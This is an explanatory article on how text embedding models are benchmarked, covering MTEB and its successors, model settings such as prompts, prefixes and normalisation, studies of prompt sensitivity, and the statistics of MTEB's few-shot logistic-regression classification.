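# How text embedding models are benchmarked: protocols, metrics and reliability

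## What text embeddings are and how their benchmarks are organised

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder computes from a text. The encoder turns a two-word query and a page of prose into vectors of the same length, and developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. People use embeddings to search documents by meaning, group texts by topic, spot duplicates and supply the input for classifiers. Benchmarks measure how well an encoder's vectors serve such uses. The best known is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which began in 2022 as one collection of datasets and has since grown into a software package, a public leaderboard and dozens of separate benchmarks.

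### From text to vector

Recent encoders are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They split the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), compute a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it, and merge the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. Older encoders such as GloVe look up one stored vector per word, regardless of context, and average those, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding.

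Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The models that Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, tested produced between 1.2 and 16.4 kilobytes per text, which at four bytes a number comes to roughly 300 and 4,096 numbers. EmbeddingGemma 2, a Google model from October 2026, gives 768, according to CodeSOTA's *MTEB evidence for choosing embeddings* (2026). Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder maps three texts as follows:

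- "Where is my parcel?" → a = (3, 4)
- "My package has not arrived." → b = (4, 3)
- "How long do I boil an egg?" → c = (4, −3)

The usual measure of how alike two texts are is the cosine similarity of their vectors, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

All three vectors have length 5. For the two parcel texts, the numerator is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the parcel and the egg, the numerator is 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0, so the similarity is 0. The scale runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Vector length doesn't affect the similarity. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is still 0.96.

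Absolute cosine values are not directly comparable between models. One encoder may give almost every pair of texts a cosine between 0.7 and 0.9, while another spreads the same pairs from 0 to 1, so a cut-off of 0.8 that works for one may be useless for the other. If both put the pairs in the same order, they get the same score on most tasks, because most of the main metrics depend only on order.

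The encoder's parameters do not change during an evaluation. The evaluator embeds the texts and computes a score from the vectors. If a task requires training, the evaluator trains only a small model that takes the vectors as input. This matches how people use embeddings. A company with a million documents embeds each of them once, stores the vectors, and handles a new query with one run of the encoder and a million fast cosine calculations. A cross-encoder, which takes a query and a document together and outputs a score for the pair, would need a million runs for every query. If the company retrained its encoder for each new purpose, it would have to embed the million documents again.

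Fixing the encoder also keeps the score interpretable. If evaluators trained each encoder further on each dataset, a weak one could learn the task from the training examples, and the score would depend on the quality of the tuning as well as that of the released vectors. Muennighoff and colleagues could also test commercial models whose owners sell embeddings but do not release the weights, because their benchmark requires only that a model return one vector of consistent shape for each text in a list.

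### The task families

MTEB's *Tasks* defines a task as a dataset with instructions for running a model on it and scoring the output. Tasks with the same scoring procedure form a task family, and each task has one main metric, which is reported on the leaderboard. The table below describes the procedures of the 2022 benchmark. Its last column gives the number of datasets in the benchmark's English part, now called MTEB(eng, v1).

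| Task family | Input | Procedure | Main metric | English datasets, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Labelled texts, in a training set and a test set | Fit a logistic regression to the training vectors, predict the test labels | Accuracy (share of correct labels) | 12 |
| Clustering | Texts with known topics | Group the vectors with k-means, compare the groups with the topics | V-measure (agreement between clusters and labels) | 11 |
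| Pair classification | Pairs of texts with a yes/no label, such as duplicate or not | Sort the pairs by cosine similarity | Average precision (high when the "yes" pairs come first) | 3 |
| Reranking | A query with a list of relevant and irrelevant texts | Sort the list by cosine similarity to the query | Mean average precision (the same, averaged over queries) | 4 |
| Retrieval | Queries, a document collection, and records of which documents are relevant | Rank the whole collection for each query | nDCG@10 (credit for relevant documents in the first ten, more near the top) | 15 |
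| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Sentence pairs with human similarity ratings | Compare the order of the cosines with the order of the ratings | Spearman correlation (agreement between two orderings) | 10 |

The last two of the original eight families are smaller. Bitext mining finds each sentence's translation in a second language, and its main metric is F1. Summarisation measures the cosine similarity between machine-written and human-written summaries, and its main metric is the Spearman correlation between those similarities and human ratings. Summarisation has one English dataset, which brings the total number of English datasets to 56.

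The task families test different properties of the same vectors. MTEB's *Overview* describes classification as a test of whether the categories are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them, and clustering as a test of whether distances reflect meaning across the whole collection. An encoder can do well on classification and badly on clustering. If spam and ordinary mail differ in a handful of coordinates out of 768, a logistic regression trained on labelled examples will give those coordinates large weights. K-means uses no labels and weighs all coordinates equally, so it may well group the mail by subject instead. Retrieval is difficult for another reason, which is that a query and the document that answers it are often quite different kinds of text. Reranking is similar to retrieval, and the two share one implementation in the current package, but a reranking task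 comes with a list of candidate documents for each query.

In the 2022 results, which are now dated, no model came first in all seven English task families, and a model that did well in one family could do poorly in another. The supervised version of SimCSE, a model fine-tuned on sentence pairs, scored 79.1 on STS, 17 points above GloVe's averaged word vectors. On retrieval it scored 21.8 and GloVe 21.6, so choosing SimCSE over GloVe for search because of its STS score would have gained almost nothing. GTR and ST5 are a cleaner comparison because both use the encoder half of the same language model, T5, and differ only in their fine-tuning data. In the base size, GTR led by 11 points on retrieval (44.7 to 33.6), while ST5 led by 4 on STS (81.1 to 77.1).

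Tasks also differ in the length of their texts. In sentence-to-sentence (S2S) tasks, both texts are single sentences, as in all the STS datasets of 2022. Sentence-to-paragraph (S2P) covers retrieval tasks in which the query is one sentence and the documents are long paragraphs. Paragraph-to-paragraph (P2P) tasks compare long texts with each other. Some datasets appear in two forms. For example, the S2S version of ArxivClustering contains only the titles of scientific papers, and the P2P version adds the abstracts. MTEB sets no limit on input length, and each model truncates text that exceeds its own limit, so two encoders with different limits may process different amounts of the same long document. The package is replacing these labels with "t2t" (text to text), which is used alongside "t2i" (text to image), but S2S and P2P remain in the names of many tasks.

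### From SemEval to MMTEB

For years researchers judged embeddings mainly on STS. The SemEval workshops released a new STS dataset every year from 2012 to 2016, and these became the standard test. A single STS dataset is narrow, so SentEval (2018) gathered several into one toolkit, along with tasks that train a classifier on top of the embeddings. It did not include retrieval or clustering, which compare vectors directly. BEIR (2021) covered retrieval with datasets from many fields, including COVID-19 research, financial questions and fact-checking, to test how a search model performs on material it has not trained on.

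By 2022, a model's STS and BEIR scores could come from different papers with different evaluation pipelines. Muennighoff and colleagues objected that preprocessing and settings may influence such results, so an apparent improvement might come from the pipeline rather than the model. MTEB combined the SemEval and BEIR data with many other datasets in one interface. It covered 58 datasets in eight families and 112 languages, and they evaluated 33 models on it.

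That left two problems, limited language coverage and long computing times. Only 10 of the 58 datasets were multilingual, and the English part could take two days on an A100, a data-centre GPU, even for a moderately sized language model. These problems compound each other, because researchers who work on languages with little data tend to have little computing power too. In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) addressed both with an open collaboration that produced more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. They ran two small multilingual models on each submitted task and looked for faults in the data or code if the scores were within 2% of chance, were nearly perfect, or hardly differed between the two models. The last check matters most for a benchmark, since a task on which all models score alike cannot help rank them.

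The number of languages depends on the version of the paper. In the ICLR 2025 proceedings version, *MMTEB* (2025), it is more than 1,000. Very few datasets can account for much of such a total. One bitext mining task, built from partial Bible translations, covers 829 languages by itself. A benchmark with a large language count therefore may not test search or classification in each of those languages.

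Models are tested on smaller benchmarks drawn from the 500 tasks, rather than on all of them at once. Enevoldsen and colleagues built these benchmarks by dropping tasks whose scores they could predict from scores on the remaining tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| MTEB(eng, v1) | 56 | The English part of the 2022 benchmark |
| MTEB(eng, v2) | 41 | Its faster successor |
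| MTEB(Multilingual) | 132 | More than 250 languages |
| MTEB(Europe) | 74 | European languages |
| MTEB(Indic) | 23 | Languages of India and its region |

The two English versions of MTEB are different tests, so their scores are not comparable. Version 2 omits datasets that developers often train their models on, such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and its document collections contain about 2% of the original documents. A model with 7 billion parameters finishes it in 3.11 hours on an H100, a newer GPU. Older papers and model pages often give an "MTEB score" without a version. An English score like this from before 2025 is nearly always from version 1.

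### MTEB in late 2026

The package's version numbers are separate from those of the benchmarks. The maintainers released version 2 of the package in October 2025, months after MTEB(eng, v2) appeared. They explained in the announcement (MTEB, 2025) that years of contributions had bloated the code, and that they needed a rewrite to support images and search systems that do not use embeddings. Releases are now frequent. Version 2.27.22 is dated 23 November 2026 (Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers, 2026), and by 1 December MTEB had reached 2.27.33. Individual tasks also have versions, as in "Banking77Classification.v2". A complete description of a result includes the package version, the benchmark version and the tasks.

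The route to the leaderboard has become stricter. At the launch, as Hugging Face's *MTEB* explained, developers ran the package and pasted the scores into the description file of their own model. The MTEB maintainers have closed that route, because they want reliable metadata. Under the present rules, in MTEB's *Adding a Model*, a developer goes through these steps:

1. Add an entry for the model to the package, with its size, vector length, maximum input length, prompts and the datasets it trained on.
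2. Run the package on the chosen benchmarks.
3. Submit the result files to a public repository, where the maintainers review them.

The maintainers aim to review submitted files within a week, and scores appear on the leaderboard about a day after they accept the files. According to MTEB's *Submit Results*, the maintainers may ask about suspicious scores or about leakage of test data into training. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) also describes software that automatically validates the datasets and runs tests whenever the code changes. Still, submitters normally run the evaluation themselves, and developers supply their own lists of training datasets. The model must be public, either as downloadable weights or through a paid interface, so an outsider who doubts a score can repeat the run.

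The leaderboard now hosts benchmarks for much more than general English text. MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* lists BEIR, BRIGHT (1,384 real queries that take some reasoning to match with the right document), LongEmbed for long documents, ChemTEB for chemistry, a Japanese benchmark with 28 datasets, and HUME, whose 16 tasks people have also done, so that model and human scores can be compared. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* has 30 retrieval tasks in 22 languages from fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Some of its datasets are private, which makes them hard to train on, but the maintainers have for now removed the private results from the leaderboard. Beyond text, *MIEB* (2025) has 130 image tasks, MTEB's *MAEB* has 30 audio tasks and is still in beta, and another benchmark covers video.

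These benchmarks overlap. The retrieval part of MTEB(eng, v1) reuses BEIR's datasets. MTEB(Code), for searching program code, has twelve tasks, including all ten from CoIR, another code benchmark on the same leaderboard. Good scores on both MTEB(Code) and CoIR are therefore little more evidence of a model's ability than a good score on one.

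## Setting up the model: prompts, prefixes, normalisation and versions

Before running any task, an evaluator has to set the model revision, pooling method, maximum text length, normalisation, similarity function, query and document prefixes, task prompts, numerical precision, and dataset and software versions. Each of these settings can change a model's score.

### The settings in order

Developers sometimes upload new weights under an existing model name, so identifying a model exactly requires its revision, an identifier for one specific upload. According to MTEB's *Models*, a model's entry in the package can name a revision, and the software then stops with an error if a user requests a different one. Evaluators have no such check for commercial models they call over the internet and, according to *Maintaining MTEB*, have to trust that the provider still serves the same model.

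Pooling merges the token vectors into one. Some encoders average them, while others keep only the vector of the first or last token. Suppose the three tokens of a text have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a query has the vector (1, 0). Averaging gives the text the vector (0.67, 0.33), whose cosine with the query is 0.89. Taking the last token gives (0, 1) and a cosine of 0. Evaluators should use the pooling method the developers used in training, because a different one may produce vectors of little use. INSTRUCTOR, the model that popularised written instructions for embeddings, averages over the tokens of the text but leaves out those of the instruction (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *One Embedder, Any Task*). *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (2024) compared pooling methods for encoders built from language models and found that keeping the original framework often worked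 best.

Truncating a text at the model's maximum length can remove relevant content, such as the answer to a query. With a limit of 512 tokens, the embedding of a 2,000-token document covers only about the first quarter. Prompts count towards the limit too, so a 30-token instruction leaves 482 tokens for the text.

Normalisation divides a vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1. This doesn't change cosine similarity, but it can change measures that depend on length. Take the query (3, 4) and the documents (4, 3) and (12, 0). Their cosines with the query are 0.96 and 0.6, so the first document ranks higher. Their dot products with the query are 24 and 36, so the second document ranks higher by that measure. After normalisation, the dot product equals the cosine, and the first document ranks higher on both. Normalisation can also change classification and clustering scores,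 because logistic regression and k-means work directly on the coordinates.

An MTEB model entry records the similarity function. Most models use cosine similarity, but the evaluator should not assume it. Some models produce only a narrow range of similarities. According to *bge base en*, the description page of a BGE model, that model's similarities range from about 0.6 to 1 because of a training parameter.

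Prefixes are short fixed strings in front of a text. Input to the E5 models should have "query: " before a query and "passage: " before a document, because their developers trained them on texts in that format. Whether an evaluation includes the prefixes can depend on the software. According to Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB*, MTEB uses prompts automatically if the developer has stored them in the model's configuration. NVIDIA's evaluation software also runs MTEB, but its templates for query and document prompts are empty by default, so someone who evaluates E5 with it has to fill them in unless the server that hosts the model adds the prefixes.

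A task prompt is a written instruction describing what the embedding is for. Su and colleagues used "Represent the Wikipedia question for retrieving supporting documents:" for queries and a different instruction for documents, so the same sentence gets different vectors for different purposes. The template that joins the instruction to the query matters as well as the wording. MTEB combines them into a string such as "Instruction: … Query: …", and each model has its own pattern.

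Leaving out the instruction can lower a model's score by more than 10 points. In *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 55.9 without an instruction and 68.4 with one when clustering New York Times articles, and 42.7 and 58.1 on FewNerd, another clustering dataset. But on a test of sentence similarity under instructions, its correlation was about zero either way (0.0 without the instruction and −1.7 with it, on a scale where 100 is perfect).

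Precision is the number of bits per coordinate. Embeddings usually consist of floating-point numbers, but some models can also return 8-bit integers or single bits, which saves storage. A single bit keeps only the coordinate's sign. The parcel texts from the first section, (3, 4) and (4, 3), both become (+, +), so their vectors are now identical and their cosine rises from 0.96 to 1. The egg text, (4, −3), becomes (+, −) and keeps its cosine of 0 with the first parcel text. Some models also let users shorten the vector by dropping coordinates from the end. Cutting the three example vectors to their first coordinate leaves 3, 4 and 4, so the egg text now has a cosine of 1 with both parcel texts. Compression distorts these two-coordinate vectors more than it would a vector of 768, but a score from full-size vectors still does not apply to compressed ones.

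### Reproducing the developers' own scores

The maintainers of MTEB ran into most of these settings when they stopped copying scores from developers' model pages and began collecting results that others could reproduce. *Maintaining MTEB* lists six obstacles:

- Some models need prefixes, as E5 does.
- Some need a different prompt for each type of task, such as the models from the company Nomic.
- In retrieval, E5-mistral adds prompts to both queries and passages, and NV-Embed only to queries.
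- Some models, including Nomic's version of ModernBERT, do not normalise their embeddings.
- Some take extra parameters. In jina-v3 a task type selects a small set of additional weights.
- Some, such as CDE, encode in several stages and store embeddings along the way.

The BGE models scored considerably lower when the maintainers evaluated them without prefixes, and the maintainers could reproduce the reported performance only after adding prefix support to the package. None of the six obstacles involves a false claim by a developer. A gap between a reported and a reproduced score initially suggests a difference in set-up, so it makes sense to check the settings before doubting the reported score.

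A change in the package can also cause such a gap. In *Replicating JinaV4 results using MTEB*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user running the same model on the same data kept getting lower retrieval scores than Jina AI had reported. Jina replied that the probable cause was that MTEB had renamed the prompt type "passage" to "document", and the code connecting the Jina model to the package had not been updated properly.

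The MTEB family now runs every model in the configuration its developers declare. *MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026), the video benchmark, rejected a common setting for the number of video frames because it would have given half the models input unlike their training data. It also passes task instructions only to models trained to use them. This approach seems right, but it means the benchmark compares models together with their settings, so a developer who finds a better prompt gets a better score with the same weights.

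### Versions and run settings

*Maintaining MTEB* describes four levels of versioning, each for a different source of change:

| Level | What it fixes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The evaluation procedure | For example, when the maintainers introduce stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of the classes |
| Dataset | The exact revision of the data | When someone finds wrong labels or duplicates |
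| Model | The weights, or the version of a commercial interface | When the developer releases an update |
| Code | The MTEB package | With each release |

A change in the prompt, prefix, normalisation or version could move a score from 71 to 73 between two runs. An evaluator can test the effect of one by holding the other three constant. Scores can also vary by chance in tasks that involve random choices, such as the starting point of k-means, so the package fixes the random seeds.

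A new major version of the package may break existing code, a minor version is supposed to add tasks without affecting existing results, and a patch is supposed to fix bugs or documentation. The maintainers admit that they have sometimes put breaking changes into minor and patch releases, mostly during the large rewrite for more languages. They have since paid more attention to compatibility, but it is still safer to record the full version number.

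Even the package's maintainers, Enevoldsen and colleagues, could not run all the models for the multilingual benchmark on one version. They fixed bugs in the package during the evaluation, and repeating all the earlier runs would have cost too much. They did run every model on the same version of each task, so scores on one task are comparable across models, but a model's average combines results from several versions of the package.

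Such mixtures are now routine because the package can download published results and run only what is missing. El Assadi and colleagues describe more detailed record-keeping for these mixed results. Each result file now contains the full settings of the run, including the model configuration and task parameters. The package also records its own version for each subset of a dataset, such as one language, instead of once per file. If an evaluator adds Finnish to a task six months later, the file shows which version produced the Finnish score. Submitters can also file results under a named experiment, which keeps a test with shortened vectors, for example, separate from the model's standard results.

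### How far the prompt moves the score

Good records make a run repeatable, but the leaderboard still shows the result of one prompt per task. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much results depend on that prompt. They tested six models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a small KaLM model, and the small, base and large versions of BGE v1.5) on 11 datasets covering retrieval, classification, clustering and STS. For each dataset, three language models each wrote 15 prompts from the task's name and description. After removing near-duplicates, they ran every model with the remaining 38 to 45 prompts per dataset, which averaged about eight words.

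To compare the spread across datasets with different metrics, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

If a model scores 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84 with three prompts, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the coefficient of variation is 0.04/0.80 = 5%. With scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, it is 0.20/0.50 = 40%. The coefficient is also higher when the mean is lower, even if the standard deviation is the same. Scores of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24 have the same standard deviation as the first set, but a coefficient of 20%.

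The median coefficient was between 2 and 6%. At a mean of 0.80, that is a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points on a scale of 100, and leaderboard neighbours often differ by less. For the BGE models the coefficient reached 30 to 45% on some datasets. These are some of the best and worst results:

| Model and dataset | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| KaLM, clustering of StackExchange titles | 0.777, "Cluster these StackExchange titles:" | 0.556, "Group similar texts:" |
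| bge-base, sentiment of tweets | 0.518, "Label this example:" | 0.417, default prompt |
| bge-small, similarity of news articles (STS22) | 0.674, a prompt that names the task and mentions news articles | 0.469, default prompt |
| bge-large, retrieval of evidence for claims (FEVER) | 0.873, default prompt | 0.309, "Text representation for retrieval:" |
| bge-small, retrieval of arguments (Touché) | 0.576, default prompt | 0.009, a prompt that names the task |

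The default prompt, which produces the leaderboard score, could give a model its highest or its lowest score. On STS14 and STS15 it gave all six models their highest, but on STS22 it gave all three BGE models their lowest. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen list "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" as the BGE default on all 11 datasets. That wording fits STS14 as poorly as it fits classifying the sentiment of tweets, yet on STS14 it beat every alternative, so how well a prompt's wording fits the task is evidently a poor guide to the score.

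For most models, the reported score was above the median score across that model's prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this prompt hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and publish the one that worked. It breaks no submission rule and requires no bad intent, since a developer can do it just by trying ten prompts during development and keeping the best.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then reranked the six models with a Borda count, which combines the models' positions on the individual tasks. With default prompts, KaLM and Qwen3 took the first two places, E5 was third and the BGE models took the last three. Next, they gave one model its best prompts and left the others on their defaults, as a single developer could. This moved bge-large from fifth place to third, ahead of E5. That rise is uncertain, because when they repeated the ranking on 1,000 random resamples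 of the tasks and prompts, bge-large had a mean rank of 3.9 and E5 had a mean rank of 3.1, both with a 90% interval of 3 to 4. KaLM and Qwen3 remained the top two throughout this milder test.

In the extreme case, one model got its best prompts and the other five got their worst. Any of the six could then come first, including bge-small, which had been last. No one can do this on the public leaderboard, because developers choose prompts only for their own models. It could happen in a paper or product announcement where one team runs all the models, so readers of such a comparison should check which prompts the losing models were given.

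The study's limits matter more for the extreme cases than for the typical spread. All six models are open and have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger and commercial models may behave differently. All the texts are English. Language models wrote the prompts, and some read more like catalogue entries than anything a user would type, with the language code "eng" or the name of a competition in the middle. One of the two authors checked 100 of the prompts and found them all acceptable. The two also wrote ten prompts per task for the BGE models, and in most cases the scores had a similar distribution. Strange wording cannot explain the FEVER result either, since "Text representation for retrieval:" is plain. A more serious limit is that BGE defaults to one fixed search prefix, so most of the forty prompts fall outside the format that the package uses for it. The coefficients of 30 to 45%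 come from the BGE models and show what happens when someone freely prompts a model that may not be suited to it, so the median of 2 to 6% is the better guide to ordinary leaderboard uncertainty.

This variation can also help users, who are free to choose the prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that trying a few prompts can gain up to 10 percentage points with almost no extra effort. The best prompt for bge-small on STS22 gained about 20 points over the default. This is legitimate if the user picks the prompt on one set of examples and measures the result on another. If a developer picks it on the test data, part of the gain may be luck that will not carry over to new texts.

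### What a good prompt does to the vector

Prompts unrelated to the task can work as well as prompts that describe it. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested about 50 instructions on eight models of up to 8 billion parameters, well above the sizes in the previous study. For one task, matching science questions with their answers, the prompts included sensible retrieval instructions, instructions for other tasks, such as grouping documents by topic, and a string of random keystrokes. The retrieval instructions did better as a group for seven of the eight models, but unrelated ones regularly did just as well. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the highest-scoring models, the random keystrokes were among the best instructions.

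A partial explanation is how far each instruction moved the query's vector from its position without an instruction. Myntti and colleagues found that, for seven of the eight models, the instructions that moved the vector least had the highest scores.

They suspected that the test did not require the model to use the instruction. The collection contains only answers, so a model that looks for any text similar to the question will find an answer. They therefore added a paraphrase of every question to the collection. A model that uses the instruction should still return the answer, while one that relies on similarity will return the paraphrase. The best model had ranked the right answer first for 21% of the questions, but did so for only 6% once the paraphrases were added. On a second task, finding translations, the best result of bge-m3 fell from 99% to 47%, but two other models stayed above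 95%. So models can learn to use an instruction, but the standard test does not show which ones have. Further training with such paraphrases as negative examples raised Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from 1% to 47% on another question-answering dataset with paraphrases added, and lowered its score on the ordinary version by less than two points.

### Remedies

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend that benchmarks use several prompts per task. If evaluators choose the prompts in advance and use the same set for all models that accept free instructions, no developer gains from a lucky prompt. Running several prompts multiplies the computing time for classification, clustering and STS. It adds less for retrieval, because many models put the instruction only on the query, so the evaluator can embed the large document collection once and re-embed only the queries. A model with a fixed prefix should keep it,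 since free instructions would test a feature its developers never offered.

A second option is to keep the main score and report the spread across prompts next to it. A reader who sees "0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over 40 prompts" knows not to make much of a rival's 0.82. The lowest score is also useful, particularly for a product whose customers write their own instructions. Both methods vary only the prompt; rewording the test texts is a separate check.

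Developers can also reduce the problem when they design and train a model. Su and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and found that the gap between the best and the worst shrank considerably when the training data included 300 extra datasets with varied instructions. They concluded that INSTRUCTOR was robust to rewording. But five paraphrases are a much milder test than forty independent prompts, and the results for newer models suggest that such robustness can't be assumed. Developers can instead permit only a small, fixed set of prompts, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen give the Jina v5 models as an example. This leaves little to tune, and users run the model in the same form in which it was benchmarked. It also makes the model less flexible, because a user who wants to cluster reviews by product rather than by sentiment can't specify that in the prompt.

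## Classification with a few-shot logistic regression

Classification tasks measure how easily a probe, a small classifier trained on the fixed embeddings, can learn to sort texts into categories. MTEB's probe is a logistic regression trained on very few examples, usually 8 to 16 per class.

### The procedure

An evaluation on one dataset runs as follows:

1. Draw 8 to 16 texts from each class of the training set. The default is 8, and a task can set its own number.
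2. Embed these texts and the test texts.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the training embeddings and their labels, stopping after at most 100 iterations of the fitting algorithm.
4. Predict a class for every test text and compute the accuracy and other metrics.
5. Repeat with new training texts until there are ten sets of scores, and average them. The test texts stay the same, so the encoder needs to embed them only once.

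Muennighoff and colleagues mention neither the sampling nor the repetition in their shorter 2022 account. Someone who followed the paper literally would use all of the roughly 10,000 training texts in Banking77, a set of customer questions to an online bank, and would probably get a higher score than the package reports. Tomoro AI's *Classification* describes another toolkit that uses few-shot probes. It draws the same number of texts for each label, trains a logistic regression with few iterations, and averages over several runs.

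With 8 texts per class, a two-class task has 16 training texts. Banking77 has 77 classes, so it has 616. With 16 per class, the numbers are 32 and 1,232.

MTEB's published task code sets the random seed to 42 by default, so two people who run the same version of a task train on the same texts. The code also has a function that cuts a large test set to 2,048 texts by default and keeps the class proportions.

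### The classifier and its penalty

For two classes, logistic regression computes the probability that a text with embedding x belongs to class 1:

$$P(1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The weight vector w has one number per coordinate of the embedding, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts class 1 if w·x + b is above zero, which means the probability of class 1 is above 0.5. Scaled to length 1, the parcel question and the egg question from the first section are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). With w = (0, 2) and b = 0, their scores are 1.6 and −1.2, so their probabilities of being about a delivery are 0.83 and 0.23. With more than two classes, each class has its own w and b, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

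Fitting the model means finding the w and b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2-C\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where y_i is the correct label of training text i. The sum favours weights that give the correct labels a high probability. The first term is the penalty, which favours small weights, and C sets the balance between the two: the smaller C is, the stronger the penalty. MTEB uses the logistic regression from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, with the library's default of C = 1 for every model.

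The penalty is necessary because 16 texts are too few to determine a thousand weights. In 15 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 16 points perfectly however they are labelled, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than 15 dimensions. The classifier could therefore fit even meaningless labels without a training error, so perfect accuracy on the training texts is no evidence that the embeddings are good. The same usually holds for Banking77, because its 616 texts are fewer than the 768 or 1,024 coordinates of many encoders.

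Infinitely many boundaries fit the 16 texts, and the penalty decides which one the classifier uses. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

$$w=C\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,x_i$$

where y_i is now 1 or 0 and p_i is the probability of class 1 that the fitted model gives to text i. So w is a weighted sum of the 16 training embeddings. If part of a test embedding is perpendicular to all 16 of them, that part has no effect on the prediction. With 1,000 coordinates, this rules out at least 984 directions, and the classifier has to get by with the rest. An encoder does well if the classes differ by a lot compared with the variation inside each class, because then even a few texts point in roughly the right direction.

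A probe can also use information that barely affects cosine similarity. In the 2022 results, included here only as history, plain BERT, a language model not fine-tuned for embeddings, scored 61.7 on classification and GloVe scored 57.3. On retrieval, which compares the vectors directly, BERT scored 10.6 and GloVe 21.6. BERT's vectors held more information about the classes than GloVe's, but a trained classifier was needed to extract it.

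### Why vector length matters

The penalty depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the length of the embeddings. If every embedding becomes ten times as long, weights a tenth as large give the same predictions, and the penalty on them is a hundred times smaller. In general, multiplying all embeddings by s has the same effect on the classifier as multiplying C by s².

Rescaling the vectors can change predictions. Suppose class A has training texts at (1, 0) and (1, 4), class B has texts at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), and C is 1. The fitted weights are about (0.76, 0.49), with b = 0. A test text at (1, −1) scores 0.76 − 0.49 = 0.27 and goes to class A. If all the vectors, including the test text's, are divided by 10, every cosine similarity stays the same, but the fitted weights become about (0.19, 0.37). The test text then scores 0.019 − 0.037 = −0.018 and goes to class B.

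The formula for w explains the switch. With short vectors, the penalty keeps all the probabilities near 0.5, so every training text counts about equally and w points from the average of class B to the average of class A. With long vectors, the classifier can give the easy texts probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their terms in the sum almost vanish and the texts nearest the boundary determine its position.

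The regularisation is strong for embeddings of length 1. With 8 texts per class and class averages 0.5 apart, the classifier gives the two averages probabilities of only about 0.6 and 0.4. Some models do not normalise their embeddings, and if a model's vectors have a length of about 10, its probe behaves like one trained on unit-length embeddings with C = 100. The same protocol can therefore produce quite different classifiers for two encoders, and neither level of regularisation is better for all data.

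An evaluator who suspects that this explains a gap between two models' scores can normalise both sets of embeddings and rerun the task. Choosing the best C for each model would be fairer in principle, but 16 texts are too few to do it well. If the evaluator holds back four to compare settings, the accuracy on those four can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

### How precise the average of ten draws is

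Eight texts may represent a class well or badly, so the score changes from draw to draw. Suppose the accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points over the ten draws. The standard error of their mean is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.63$$

which makes a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either side. The fixed seed doesn't reduce this uncertainty. It makes everyone get the same average, but a different seed would give a different one, and half a point of movement would be nothing unusual. The result files list the ten scores separately, so readers can compute the standard deviation for themselves.

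All models should train on the same draws. A set of unusually clear examples helps every encoder, and much of that luck cancels out when both models in a comparison share it. Suppose two models each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 across the draws. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2-2\cdot 0.8\cdot 2\cdot 2}\approx 1.26$$

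and the standard error of the mean difference is 0.40. With separate draws for each model it would be 0.89. A lead of 1 point is 2.5 standard errors in the first case and 1.1 in the second. A later section deals with tests for such comparisons.

Averaging over datasets also reduces the standard error. If the average on each dataset has a standard error of 0.63, the mean over the twelve English classification datasets of 2022 has a standard error of 0.63/√12 = 0.18. Two sizes of the ST5 model, Large and XL, scored 72.3 and 72.8 in that year's results. With separate draws for each model, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.26, so the half-point gap would be about two standard errors.

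These figures cover only the choice of training texts. The test set is also a sample, and the ten runs all use the same one, so repetition does nothing about its luck. At an accuracy of 80% on 2,048 test texts, the standard error from this source is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\cdot 0.2}{2048}}\approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.63 from the draws. Together they come to about 1.1. For smaller test sets it is worse. The corrected version of AJGT, a collection of Jordanian tweets in MTEB's *Classification*, has 900 test texts, so the standard error at 80% is 1.3 points however many times the evaluator redraws the training set.

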